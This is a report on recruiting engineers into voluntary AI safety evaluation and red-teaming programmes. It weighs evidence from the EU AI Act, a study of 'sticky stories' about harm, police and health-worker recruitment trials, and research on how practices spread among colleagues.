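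Some tests are too important to depend on volunteers. If a company has decided not to release a model until someone has checked whether it would help a user build a weapon, the check has to happen even if nobody signs up. That is a reason to make the test compulsory, but not every engineer has to take part. The company can pay specialists to run it and ask volunteers to look for faults that the required tests don't cover.

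A company could sort tests into the two groups by asking what would happen if no volunteers came. If the product would be released with a serious danger unexamined, the test should be part of somebody's job. If the company would only lose some extra ideas about what might go wrong, volunteers are enough.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, companies also have a legal duty to train staff. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way and understand their risks. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them in their work.

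The duty is weaker than it used to be. From 2 February 2025, companies had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that wording. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

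Employers have a lot of freedom in how they comply. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. Companies can use anything from self-study to advanced training in several stages. The regulator does recommend keeping records of what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part. A lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the company's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

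Article 4 places the duty on the company and doesn't require every employee to attend a course. A company could therefore combine a short compulsory course with optional sessions, though optional sessions that nobody attended would be poor evidence that the company had supported anyone's learning. Deployers of high-risk systems have less freedom. Interface, writing about the May 2026 provisional agreement that preceded the new regulation, noted that these deployers would still have to train the staff who operate those systems.

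The literacy duty in Article 4 gives companies little legal reason to make engineers join a red team, since it doesn't mention red-teaming or evaluation. The amended Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. Attacking an unreleased model in the company's own test environment would normally fall within that exclusion.

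### Requiring a team to supply someone

Companies that want both coverage and willing participants often require every team to take part but let its members choose who does. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, describes this arrangement in a guide to champion programmes. Snyk recommends that champions be volunteers, but warns that relying only on volunteers may leave parts of the company without a champion. The guide has no data on whether this arrangement gives better results.

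Suppose a company requires a team of eight that builds an AI agent for handling refunds to send someone to the programme. If one of them enjoys finding faults, she can volunteer, and the company gets the same recruit that an open call might have brought. The requirement could still make a difference if she had been hesitating, because she no longer has to justify the time to her teammates.

If nobody is interested, the eight engineers have to persuade one another. The job may go to the newest member, or to whoever finds it hardest to say no. That person would be attending out of guilt. Pressure from seven colleagues may be no easier to resist than pressure from a manager. The rules allow each engineer to decline only if someone else agrees to attend, so members of a team of two or three have hardly any choice.

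Snyk's guide allows one champion to serve a group of teams, so small teams could share one and choose from a larger pool. A fixed term of six months would make the job easier to accept and let a reluctant champion step down at the end. The company should also require the champion's manager to free the necessary hours, because otherwise the champion would have no time for the work.

A team asked to nominate a champion could also be allowed to answer "nobody". The central safety team would then test that team's product, taking the riskiest products first. That answer is more useful than naming a reluctant champion who never tests anything, because the company knows which teams have no one testing. If too many teams answered "nobody" for the central team to keep up, the company would need to hire more safety specialists or make testing part of some engineers' jobs.

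The rule can differ between teams. Snyk describes programmes that award champions coloured belts, as in martial arts, for training and experience. A company might want a champion with a brown or black belt on a team whose service handles sensitive data, and accept less training where the risk is low. Similarly, an AI company could require an experienced evaluator for the refund agent, which can spend the company's money, but leave participation optional for a team whose tool only summarises meeting notes.

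## What to say in the invitation

An engineer whose tool only summarises meeting notes may assume that an email about responsible AI concerns somebody else's product and delete it. Recruiters for a voluntary programme have to overcome that reaction, and the wording of the invitation is one of the few things they can change at no cost. The best evidence on wording comes from a study of how AI practitioners react to stories about harm, and from experiments on advertisements for police and health jobs. None of this research involved inviting engineers to a safety programme.

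### Coaching that did not persuade

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to interest non-champions in responsible AI. They started inside one technology organisation, where they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023. They also interviewed three data scientists and two members of the governance team, which ran the organisation's responsible AI process. An earlier version of the paper with the same title describes this part of the study in detail (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

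The governance team provided templates and training and coached people through each step, but many data scientists still did as little as they could. One completed only the part of a design template that helped with her immediate task, skipping the sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Another data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, immediately said there were none.

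Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. The data scientists had heard so much about bias by race and gender that they seemed to think responsible AI covered nothing else, so a project that involved neither race nor gender looked safe to them. This is a conjecture based on one organisation, where the researchers could take notes but not record. If it is right, another email about bias in AI would only strengthen these engineers' impression that the programme is for other people.

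### Stories about an engineer's own product

The researchers' remedy was a "sticky story", named after *Made to Stick*, a book about memorable ideas. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, so it keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift eventually breaks down, trapping for hours the one employee who depends on it. Investigators then find the same neglect in dozens of buildings.

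A sticky story should be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant. The lift story is surprising because few engineers would expect a repair schedule to discriminate. It is concrete because it has a named person and a visible failure, and severe because people get hurt and the company faces millions in costs. It would be relevant to an engineer who builds maintenance software, though not to most others. A set of stories should also be diverse, covering different kinds of harm and different victims.

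When the researchers simply asked a language model for such stories, it tended to produce general ones about race and gender. They therefore had engineers describe their own system, its purpose and a typical use, and put the description through eight steps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the writing:

1. Start from a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. List the people the system affects, including unexpected ones. For a film recommender, these might be producers as well as viewers.
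3. Add details such as age or ethnicity.
4. Write a story for each combination of harm and person.
5. Write the stories again, treating the first drafts as examples of what to avoid.
6. Sort the results into ten groups of similar stories and pick from the five smallest groups, where unusual stories are most likely to be.
7. Make each story more specific and more serious, with a second model checking the result.
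8. Keep the two stories with the greatest harm.

A recruiter could do much of this by hand, for example by listing everyone a product affects and throwing away the first idea.

The researchers compared 120 sticky stories with 120 generic ones, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. GPT-4o also did most of the judging, and rated 78 per cent of the sticky stories surprising, against 35 per cent of the generic ones. It rated fewer of the sticky stories relevant (89 per cent, against 98), because some were too dramatic to relate to. Using the same model as writer and judge is a weakness. However, a researcher who independently rated 30 stories agreed closely with the model except on severity, where it had scored the generic stories too high.

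### What the stories changed

People who don't champion responsible AI are unlikely to volunteer for a study of it, so when Nahar and colleagues recruited people to test the stories on, their adverts described a study about evaluating machine learning in general. Of the 291 people who responded, the researchers screened out those who gave unreliable replies and many who had a strong interest in responsible AI. They got usable results from 29 practitioners, each of whom received a $35 gift card.

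In a session of about an hour, each participant examined their own project twice, using part of Microsoft's template for assessing an AI system's impact to write down who the system could harm and how. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, which covered a different kind of harm, the researchers randomly gave each person either two generic stories or two sticky ones. The table shows the average per person.

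| | Generic group, first task | Generic group, second task | Sticky group, first task | Sticky group, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |

Participants with sticky stories spent about three times as long on the second task as on the first. The paper's introduction gives the increase as ten times, which its results do not support. Six people listed no harms in the first task. The five who then saw sticky stories each listed at least one harm, while the sixth, who saw generic stories, again listed none.

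The task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second. That would apply to both groups, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the comparison between tasks. The sticky group was already slightly quicker on the first task, but the gap in the second task remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The extra time and categories are harder to interpret. Some participants may have spent longer because a story confused them. The sticky stories also covered a wider range of harms by design, so participants may have got some of the new categories from the stories. All participants talked through their reasoning in front of a researcher, which probably made them more thorough than they would be at their desks.

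Two months later the researchers sent all 29 participants a follow-up survey, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as stricter checks on data labels. Of the three from the generic group, one had told the company's responsible AI team about the study, one had changed nothing and one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly. Nine replies are too few to compare the groups reliably, and people who had acted had more reason to reply.

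For a recruiter, the study's main limitation is that all the participants had already agreed to take part. An engineer who spends 17 minutes on the dangers of her own product when paid to look at them may still refuse to give up two hours a week for a programme. The study supports using a story to get her attention, but it doesn't show how many more engineers would sign up.

### Five kinds of practitioner

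Nahar and colleagues sorted the participants into five profiles:

- Two Resistors dismissed responsible AI as hype. One, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading sticky stories, this participant accepted that such a tool could be biased against code written in languages other than English.
- Six Indifferents agreed that responsible AI mattered but had done little about it. One spent seven minutes on the first task and 31 on the second, after asking for three extra stories.
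- Seven Followers did what their company's process required. The four who saw sticky stories went beyond that, while the three who saw generic ones mostly carried on ticking boxes.
- Nine Learners knew little about the subject, and several were openly curious about it.
- Five Champions were already motivated. They engaged with the task whichever kind of story they saw.

A recruiter would learn more by showing a draft invitation to a few engineers who ignored the last one than by showing it to existing volunteers such as the Champions. The volunteers may like the draft, but they would probably have liked a dull one too.

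Nahar and colleagues also suggest, as an idea for future research, that people with different profiles may respond to different qualities, with surprise working best on Indifferents and severity on Followers. The first author assigned the profiles after reviewing how people behaved in the sessions, so the same behaviour helped to define each profile and to show how people with that profile responded.

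Sticky stories could also backfire. One participant called a story "a little far-fetched", and an implausible story may make the whole subject seem irrelevant. Engineers are likely to grow numb if every invitation describes a disaster. Nahar and colleagues recommend following a story with specific things the reader can do next.

### What police recruits responded to

Experiments on job advertisements come closer to measuring uptake, because the researchers counted applications. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the public policy researcher Elizabeth Linos and the police department randomly selected nearly 10,000 of about 22,000 households to receive a postcard with one of four messages inviting someone to apply to the police. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow Appendices* (2019) gives the share of each group who applied.

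| Message on the postcard | Share who applied |
|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.21% |
| Service: "Are you ready to serve?" | 0.32% |
| Impact: "What would it mean to you?" | 0.44% |
| Career: "Looking for a long-term career?" | 0.56% |
| Challenge: "Are you up for the challenge?" | 0.60% |

Only the career and challenge postcards clearly did better than sending nothing. Among people of colour, those who got either card were four times as likely to apply as those who got none, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*. Applicants who received a postcard did as well on the tests as those who did not, and were no more likely to drop out.

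But only 73 people applied in total. If the four messages went to equal numbers of households, about eight people applied after receiving the service card and 15 after receiving the challenge card, and a gap of seven could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that a challenge appeal can work than that it works better than a service appeal.

The weak result for the service card is still surprising, because current officers say they joined to serve. In a survey of 1,194 officers described in the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019), helping people in the community was the highest-rated reason for taking the job. The team suggests that people already know the police serve the public, so they learn nothing new from the message. It also suggests that those who want a job for that reason may already have applied.

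An AI company could make the same mistake by asking its champions why they joined and putting their main reason in the invitation. If most say they wanted to make AI safe, the engineers who would respond to that appeal may have already volunteered.

Results from other cities make it hard to recommend any single appeal. In South Bend, Indiana, the best card described officers' lives at home as well as at work, and its recipients were seven times as likely to complete an application as people who got no card. In Tacoma, Washington, the best message was that the reader belonged in the police. In Washington, DC, men who got a challenge card with a photograph of a male officer were less likely to apply than men who got no card. In Portland, Oregon, a card with the words "Your neighborhood. Your police." attracted no applications, while one that stated the salary did best.

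Different appeals can also attract different people. When the Behavioral Insights Team pooled results from Chattanooga, South Bend and Tacoma, the challenge card produced the most applications, but the service card significantly raised the share of applicants who were black. A company that wants volunteers from teams it has never reached should therefore count volunteers from each team as well as the total.

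The Council on Criminal Justice summarises Linos as saying that an effective advertisement should say something new to the reader, true of the job and meaningful to the kind of person the organisation wants. This fits the variation between cities better than a rule that messages about challenge work better than messages about service, because what is new depends on what people have already heard. Nahar and colleagues similarly argue for surprise.

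### A career appeal in Zambia

A recruiter may worry that advertising personal benefits will attract the wrong people. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this from 2010, when Zambia's government was hiring community health workers for a new civil service job. In some districts, the recruitment poster had the caption "Want to serve your community?" In others, it promised a chance to "gain skills and boost your career". The posters differed only in the job benefits and colleagues they described.

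The career poster attracted applicants who were, on average, more talented but less motivated to help others. Among the most talented applicants, though, the desire to help was equally strong in both groups. Ashraf and colleagues reason that talented people have other options, so those who still apply for a rural health job must care about it. The selection panels mostly hired the most talented applicants, so the workers recruited with the career poster were more talented and just as committed.

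After hiring, all the workers received the same information about careers and trained together for a year. A survey showed that the two groups' views of the career benefits had converged by the end of the training. The career group still made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of under-fives who were underweight was 25 per cent lower in the communities it served. Because both groups had the same incentives by then, the career group's better performance probably came from who had applied.

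The result depends on having more applicants than places. A safety programme that accepts every volunteer would get the average applicant, who in Zambia was more capable but less motivated to help. The health workers were also taking a full-time job in which promotion could nearly double their pay, whereas an evaluation volunteer gives up two hours a week. A company should mention career benefits only if its promotion process rewards the work.

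### Whom to invite, and where they heard of it

The response also depends on who receives the message. In Scottsdale, Arizona, the police emailed past applicants, people who had expressed interest in city jobs, and current and former college students. Past applicants responded much more than the students, and 222 of them applied again. At an AI company, the equivalent of past applicants would be engineers who came to an earlier talk or signed up for a session and missed it.

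The wording of an email may have little effect on whether people who have already shown interest apply. In Fort Worth, Texas, researchers tested emails on 11,561 people who had filled in a form about joining the police. The application rate was 3.4 per cent with no email, 3.6 per cent with a message about service and 4.0 per cent with a message about careers. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

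Recruiters often look for the best channel by asking participants how they heard of a programme. External courses and fellowships in AI safety, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, ARENA and MATS, can ask their entrants the same question. But the answers leave out people who heard of the course and ignored it, so they cannot show which channel works best. Interviews with champions alone have the same gap.

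Counting how entrants heard about a course doesn't show which channel recruits better, because the channels may have reached different numbers of people. Suppose 50 engineers join, 30 of whom heard about the course from a colleague and 20 from a newsletter. If colleagues told 300 people and the newsletter went to 100, one in ten of those told by a colleague joined, compared with one in five of those sent the newsletter. If the newsletter went to 4,000 people, only one in 200 of them joined, and colleagues did far better. Even then, colleagues may mainly tell friends who were likely to join anyway, and an entrant who saw the newsletter twice before a colleague mentioned the course may credit only the colleague. Invitations from colleagues may well work better, but showing that would take a randomised test.

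*Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) divides police recruitment into stages, from applying to performing well and staying in the job. Success at one stage may not carry over to the next. When researchers sent inactive applicants in Chattanooga a link for choosing an exam date, 11 per cent scheduled the exam, against 5.9 per cent of those who got no link. The link did not significantly increase the number who completed the exam. The Behavioral Insights Team suggests that these applicants may need more help, such as study materials or different exam times. Similarly, a convenient sign-up link may lead more engineers to register for a session without increasing the number who attend.

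### An invitation rewritten

Here is an invented invitation of a familiar kind:

> Subject: Responsible AI needs you!
>
> Dear all,
>
> AI safety is a top priority for the company, and everyone should play their part. The Responsible AI Office is looking for passionate volunteers to join its evaluation programme. This is a chance to help us fight bias in AI and make a difference to society.
>
> If you are interested, please get in touch. More information is on the intranet.
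>
> The Responsible AI Office

The new version is for Ruth, who works on an AI agent that handles refunds:

> Subject: The refund agent paid the wrong person
>
> Hi Ruth,
>
> In a test last week, your team's refund agent sent a customer's £640 to her ex-husband. They had once shared an account, and his card was the oldest one on it. None of us had thought to test for that.
>
> You came to the red-teaming talk in June, so I wondered if you'd like to try to find the next fault. It's harder than it looks. The session lasts two hours, on Tuesday 20 or Thursday 22 October at 2 pm, and you can choose what kind of failure to look for. You don't need any experience. I'll go through two examples first and help if you get stuck.
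>
> Anil on your team will get whatever you find, and he'll tell you within a week what he plans to fix. Managers have agreed to free two hours for anyone who comes.
>
> If you'd like to take part, pick a date at this link by Friday 16 October. If not, there's no need to reply, and we don't keep a list of who says no.
>
> Piotr
> Payments engineer and evaluation volunteer

The refund story replaces the appeal to fight bias, because the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed did not connect general talk of responsible AI with their own work. The story is about Ruth's product, has specific details and involves a victim she might not have thought of. It is less dramatic than many sticky stories, so she is less likely to find it far-fetched. The recruiter should use a real fault for the same reason.

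The invitation no longer says "Make a difference to society" because the service card in Chattanooga was no better than sending nothing. The line about finding the next fault is a challenge appeal, which worked in Chattanooga and matches the one intrinsic motive that developers mentioned in the earlier interviews about software security. The backlash in Washington, DC, is a reason to keep that line mild. Promising career benefits worked in Zambia, but the invitation doesn't promise any because this company has none to offer.

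The police postcards addressed people by name, came from a real officer who was often a new recruit, and gave clear instructions and a deadline. Piotr's email copies these features. The evidence for them is indirect, because every version of the postcard had them, so the trials could not measure their separate effects. The decision to invite Ruth because she came to the talk is based on the Scottsdale result.

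Some changes come from the research on motivation. "Everyone should play their part" is controlling language, which was associated with less autonomous motivation in a classroom study. Letting Ruth choose the type of failure and decline without explanation gives her more autonomy, and the examples should help her feel competent. Naming the person who will receive her results addresses the lack of a formal plan, which was the top reason for putting off security work in the survey of developers. It also gives her the clear next step that Nahar and colleagues recommend. The promise of two free hours only helps if her manager has agreed to it before Piotr sends the email.

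The new email as a whole is untested. Police in Little Rock, Arkansas, tried a similar rewrite, sending 1,279 people who had shown interest in city jobs either a standard email or a shorter one about belonging to a team. Of those who got the standard email, 2.8 per cent applied, against 3.8 per cent for the shorter one, a difference that could be due to chance. A company could test the new email, as it could a badge, by sending the old and new versions to random halves of its engineers, adapting the story to each product. Even if the new version clearly did better, the company would not know which of the changes was responsible.

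## How participation spreads through colleagues and opinion leaders

Comparing two invitation emails works best if each engineer responds only to the one she received. But an engineer might forward hers to a teammate, or go to the session because a colleague is going. This makes the comparison less reliable, though it can also help the recruiter, since a volunteer may bring in people who would have ignored any email. The evidence on how this happens comes from developers' use of software tools, a university benefits fair and hospitals, not from AI safety programmes.

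### What makes a practice spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers first developed his theory of diffusion to explain how farmers took up new breeds of corn. In his account, a few people try something early and others watch or ask how it went before deciding for themselves. Five qualities make a practice more likely to spread. Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?*, collected explanations from Google developers of why some software tools had caught on there and others hadn't, and those explanations illustrate most of the five:

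- Advantage means that people think the practice is better than what they do now. Some developers passed over a tool that rebuilds code automatically because they didn't expect it to save them much work.
- Fit means that it suits their existing work. Other developers couldn't use the same tool because their team relied on an older technology.
- Simplicity means that people can understand it without much effort. The author of a tool for debugging long builds admitted that its output was wordy and didn't offer a solution.
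- Ease of trial means that people can test it before committing themselves. A tool for comparing screenshots attracted many questions but few extra users, which its author blamed on the set-up it needed.
- Visibility means that others can see it in use. A search tool gained users for years, perhaps because developers put it into scripts that the whole company could read. A tool that ran only on a developer's own machine did not grow in the same way.

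A recruiter can build some of these qualities into a two-hour evaluation session. Ruth's invitation offered a problem in her own product (fit), two worked examples (simplicity) and a single session with no further commitment (ease of trial). Advantage is harder to provide, because most of the benefit goes to customers rather than to the engineer who gave up her afternoon.

Visibility is harder still because when AI safety work succeeds, there is nothing to see. The work is preventative, like the security tools that Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) call a "preventative innovation" in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*. Everyone notices if an engineer makes the refund agent twice as fast. But if Ruth finds a fault in the agent before release and Anil repairs it, customers get the right refunds and the agent looks just as it would have if the fault had never existed.

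Colleagues also can't see much of the work while it is happening. Volunteers may test in a separate meeting, in an environment their teammates can't open, and the company may restrict access to what they find. A recruiter could make the work more visible by having a volunteer reproduce a fault in front of her team before anyone repairs it. The team could then keep the test in its shared code, where colleagues would come across it.

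### Seeing a colleague do it

Witschey and colleagues tried to measure how much visibility matters. They had interviewed 42 professional developers about security tools, which help find weaknesses in code. They then surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists, and looked for statements that predicted whether a developer used the tools.

Of the 39 reported predictors, the best predictor of whether developers used security tools was agreement with the statement "I have seen what others do using security tools". Each step up a five-point scale of agreement multiplied the odds of using the tools by 4.46. If 20 per cent of developers at one step used them, about 53 per cent would at the next. Working on software "for which security is very important" multiplied the odds by only 1.49, which would raise 20 per cent to about 27 per cent.

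These results are only correlations. Some of the influence may run the other way, because developers who already use security tools have more reason to notice colleagues using them. The users and non-users may also differ because of how they were recruited. Of the company developers who said how often they used the tools, 130 out of 194 never or almost never did, so the researchers sought more users through mailing lists for particular security tools, where only 2 of 61 were non-users. Combining the two groups meant partly comparing employees of a few companies with subscribers to specialist lists, who may differ in many other ways.

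Even so, the survey is a reason for recruiters to try demonstrations as well as warnings. Witschey and colleagues suggest pair programming, in which two developers work at one screen. In a safety programme, Ruth could similarly sit beside an experienced evaluator while he attacks her agent, or let a curious teammate sit beside her.

### How one person can decide the outcome

Uptake can change suddenly when people wait to see what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with a threshold model, in which a person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she will. Suppose 100 engineers have thresholds from 0 to 99, one at each number. The engineer with threshold 0 joins without waiting for anybody, which is enough for the engineer with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

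If the engineer with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first engineer would still join, but nobody would follow her because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. Uptake would fall from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, although 99 of the engineers would be unchanged and the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An attitude survey would find almost no difference between the two groups, but anyone who saw only the sign-up lists would probably conclude that only the first group cared about safety.

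The second group is also easy to restart. If the recruiter persuades any one of the other engineers to join regardless of how many others have, that makes two participants. The remaining engineers with threshold 2 then follow, and the chain continues until everyone has joined. In a stalled programme, one more personal invitation could therefore bring in more than one volunteer.

Nobody knows the thresholds of real engineers, and they are unlikely to form such a regular sequence. The example also assumes that everyone knows how many people have joined. If the original 100 engineers are randomly assigned to ten teams of ten, and each notices only her own teammates, participation will usually stop at the first volunteer, because the engineer with threshold 1 has only a one in eleven chance of being on that volunteer's team.

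Publishing the number of participants could help if the number is respectable. Reading that fourteen people in payments have tried the programme may reassure an engineer who was waiting for others to join, but if she read that only three of 400 engineers had signed up, she would learn that nearly everyone has stayed away.

### Why one contact may not be enough

An engineer can learn about a session from a single colleague, but it may take more than one to persuade them to join, because joining takes time and they may worry about how it will look. Damon Centola, another sociologist, argues that practices of this kind often spread only when people encounter them through several contacts, a pattern he calls complex contagion.

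If only Anil goes, Ruth may put it down to his own enthusiasm. If two more teammates go and their manager doesn't complain, she learns that people like her find the time and that the team accepts their going. She will also have somebody to sit with.

This affects where a company should look for its first volunteers. Suppose a company has 20 teams of ten engineers, and a recruiter can find 20 volunteers by asking people individually. If she finds one in each team, and everyone else needs to see two teammates take part before joining, the programme will stay at 20. If she finds two in each of ten teams, their teammates could follow and bring the total to 100, though the other ten teams would have nobody. But if seeing one teammate take part is enough, one volunteer per team is the better plan and could eventually draw in all 200 engineers.

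A recruiter won't know in advance which case she is in. She could start with pairs in some teams and single volunteers in others, then see where new people come forward. Concentrating volunteers, though, conflicts with the aim of having someone in every team.

### Colleagues who were offered nothing

An experiment at a large American university shows that an offer to some employees can change what their colleagues do. The university was holding a fair to explain staff benefits, including an optional retirement savings account. Duflo and Saez (2003), in *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions*, randomly chose some departments and sent randomly chosen employees within them a letter promising a reward for attending. The reward was $20, according to *Information and Social Interaction in Savings Decisions in the United States*, a summary by the research centre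 J-PAL.

In departments where nobody received a letter, 5 per cent of employees attended. Compared with them, people who received a letter were more than five times as likely to attend, and colleagues in the same departments who had no offer of money were three times as likely. That implies that roughly 15 per cent of those colleagues attended. Overall attendance in the departments with letters was 21 per cent.

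Far fewer people went on to join the savings plan than attended. The departments with letters had about 4,000 employees who were not enrolled in the plan when the experiment began. A year later, enrolment among them was 1.25 percentage points higher than among similar employees in the other departments, or about 50 extra savers. The effect was almost as large for those who had received no letter as for those who had.

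Duflo and Saez give three possible interpretations of that last result. The fair may have affected the two groups differently, for instance because people who came for $20 were less interested in saving than people who came with a colleague. Employees may have passed on what they learned, so some colleagues enrolled without needing their own letter. Or the reward itself may have affected motivation, perhaps by making the fair seem not worth attending without payment. The experiment could not distinguish between these interpretations.

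The attendance result is the more encouraging one for a safety programme. A recruiter who personally invites three people from a team may get a fourth and a fifth to come too. But attending a benefits fair takes one visit during the working day and could leave the visitor better off in retirement. An evaluation programme requires repeated effort on behalf of other people, so colleagues' influence could be weaker, or could fade after one session.

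The experiment also shows how a company could underestimate the effect of its invitations. The difference between people who got letters and colleagues in the same departments who did not was only about 10 percentage points (more than 25 per cent against about 15). Compared with departments where nobody got a letter, the difference was at least 20 points. The first comparison is misleading because the letters affected the colleagues too, which is a reason to randomise by team.

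### People whose advice others follow

Duflo and Saez chose their letter recipients at random, but a recruiter might do better by starting with opinion leaders. Hospitals have tested that approach in randomised trials, using respected clinicians to persuade colleagues to follow the best medical evidence. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 24 of these trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research.

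In the eighteen trials with suitable data, the median improvement in clinicians' adherence to recommended practice was 10.8 percentage points. If 50 out of 100 patients would otherwise have received the recommended care, about 61 would receive it with the help of an opinion leader. The middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points. In the five trials that compared opinion leaders alone with no intervention, the median was 9.15 points, and the middle half of the results included a very small negative effect.

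Flodgren and colleagues have only moderate confidence in these figures, because many of the trials had weaknesses that could have biased them. It is much less certain whether patients became healthier, since only three trials provided usable evidence. Similarly, an opinion leader in a safety programme might persuade ten colleagues to test a model without the model becoming any safer.

The 10.8 points are not a forecast of uptake either, because the opinion leaders were trying to change how clinicians treated patients they were already treating, whereas an engineer who joins a voluntary programme takes on extra work. The closer parallel is an engineer who persuades her teammates to add a safety check to work they already do.

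The review also did not establish what an opinion leader should do. Some taught colleagues one to one, and others visited clinics or led small groups, but most trials described the activity poorly. Flodgren and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that opinion leaders may be less influential when workshops or mail-outs make their role formal. A company could weaken the influence of someone its engineers trust by giving her a title and scheduling her for monthly presentations.

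#### How to identify them

The review distinguishes between champions, whom managers appoint and whose influence may come from that backing, and opinion leaders, who earn influence by being competent, being approachable and sharing the group's norms. One person can be both, but Microsoft's Champs, for example, are not opinion leaders just because they hold that role.

Researchers find opinion leaders in several ways, and the table applies six of them to an AI company. The weaknesses in the last column are inferences.

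| Method | What the recruiter would do | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the whole group | Have every engineer name the people whose advice she follows | Takes a survey that many may ignore |
| Ask informants | Ask a few well-connected engineers who influences each team | Misses people the informants don't know |
| Observe | Watch whose comments settle discussions | Takes time and misses private conversations |
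| Ask about self | Have engineers rate their own influence | Favours confident people |
| Use position | Choose team leads or senior engineers | Mistakes rank for influence |
| Accept volunteers | Let anyone who wants the role take it | Mistakes enthusiasm for influence |

Different methods identify different people as opinion leaders. Most of the trials used the sociometric method, in which researchers ask the whole group who its opinion leaders are, so Flodgren and colleagues could not tell whether another method would have worked better.

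The wording of the question used to find opinion leaders also matters. Clinicians may follow different people on different subjects, and engineers may do the same. If a recruiter asks engineers whom they consult about AI safety, they may name the existing volunteers or nobody. If she asks whose technical judgement they trust most, they may name a database expert whose views on safety have no special influence. A more useful question is "If you weren't sure a feature was safe to release, whose opinion would you want?" She should keep the answers private and repeat the question from time to time, since influence shifts as people change teams.

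Some companies look for talent instead. Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training, recommends in *Managers and security champions* (2021) that managers use the leaderboards of coding tournaments to spot potential champions. A tournament can show who is good at finding weaknesses in code, but not whether anyone would change their habits on the winner's advice. In the company's own survey, only 25 per cent of developers agreed that there were go-to people leading the change to secure coding, though the company does not report how many took part.

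### Google's volunteer testers

Google's Testing Grouplet is the closest case in software to engineers persuading one another to take on a neglected duty. In 2006 the company was growing fast and had costly bugs and releases that it had to withdraw, according to Google's testing blog. A small group of engineers wanted their colleagues to write more automated tests, which check that code still works after each change. Developers outnumbered testers by ten to one, according to *Testing on the Toilet*, Mediratta's summary of his talk about the group.

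The volunteers' weekly beer parties were fun but reached too few people. Classes for new engineers, talks by well-known speakers and annual "Fixit" days did better. Then somebody suggested, as a joke, putting flyers in the toilets. An engineer at headquarters in California wrote the first one, a short code example with an improvement, and a volunteer posted it in the London office. Some engineers were outraged, but most of the feedback was positive. Other engineers began writing their own, and *Testing on the Toilet* became a weekly page, which later expanded beyond testing and changed its name to *Tech on the Toilet*.

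#### What the posted tips changed

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Google's records to see whether these pages worked. They chose 12 pages that each promoted a development tool and counted how many people used the tool each day before and after the page appeared. They used a statistical model to estimate how many would have used it without the page, based on the tool's earlier use and trends in the use of other tools. In the three weeks after each page appeared, use of 11 of the 12 tools was higher than the model predicted, by margins unlikely to be chance.

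The gains varied widely, from about 264 daily users above the prediction for the automatic rebuilding tool to about one for the screenshot tool. Three tools designed for everyday work kept their gains, but use of three that developers needed only occasionally rose and then fell back. Use of an evaluation tool that engineers open once before each release might also rise and then fall back, even if they found it useful.

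The selection of tools probably favoured successes, because the researchers left out six that never reached ten users a day around the time the page appeared, and those may include some that nobody adopted. Other publicity at the same time could also explain part of an increase. Trying a command once after reading about it is also a much smaller step than joining a programme.

Restroom notices may be less effective for prevention. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers observed 1,005 people before and after putting up posters to encourage handwashing. The posters did not significantly increase it. One possible reason is that people who wash their hands rarely find out which illness they avoided, just as people who do safety work rarely find out which harm they prevented. One poster study can't confirm this explanation, but it suggests that a page about AI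 harms may not work as well as a page about a handy tool.

Posted tips may have been useful partly because engineers rarely teach one another new tools. Murphy-Hill and Murphy (2010) interviewed 18 programmers and found that learning about new tools from peers is effective but infrequent (*Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools*). A page on a wall reaches people whose teammates never mention the subject. Engineers can also show it to colleagues who ask, so posted tips and peer teaching can support each other.

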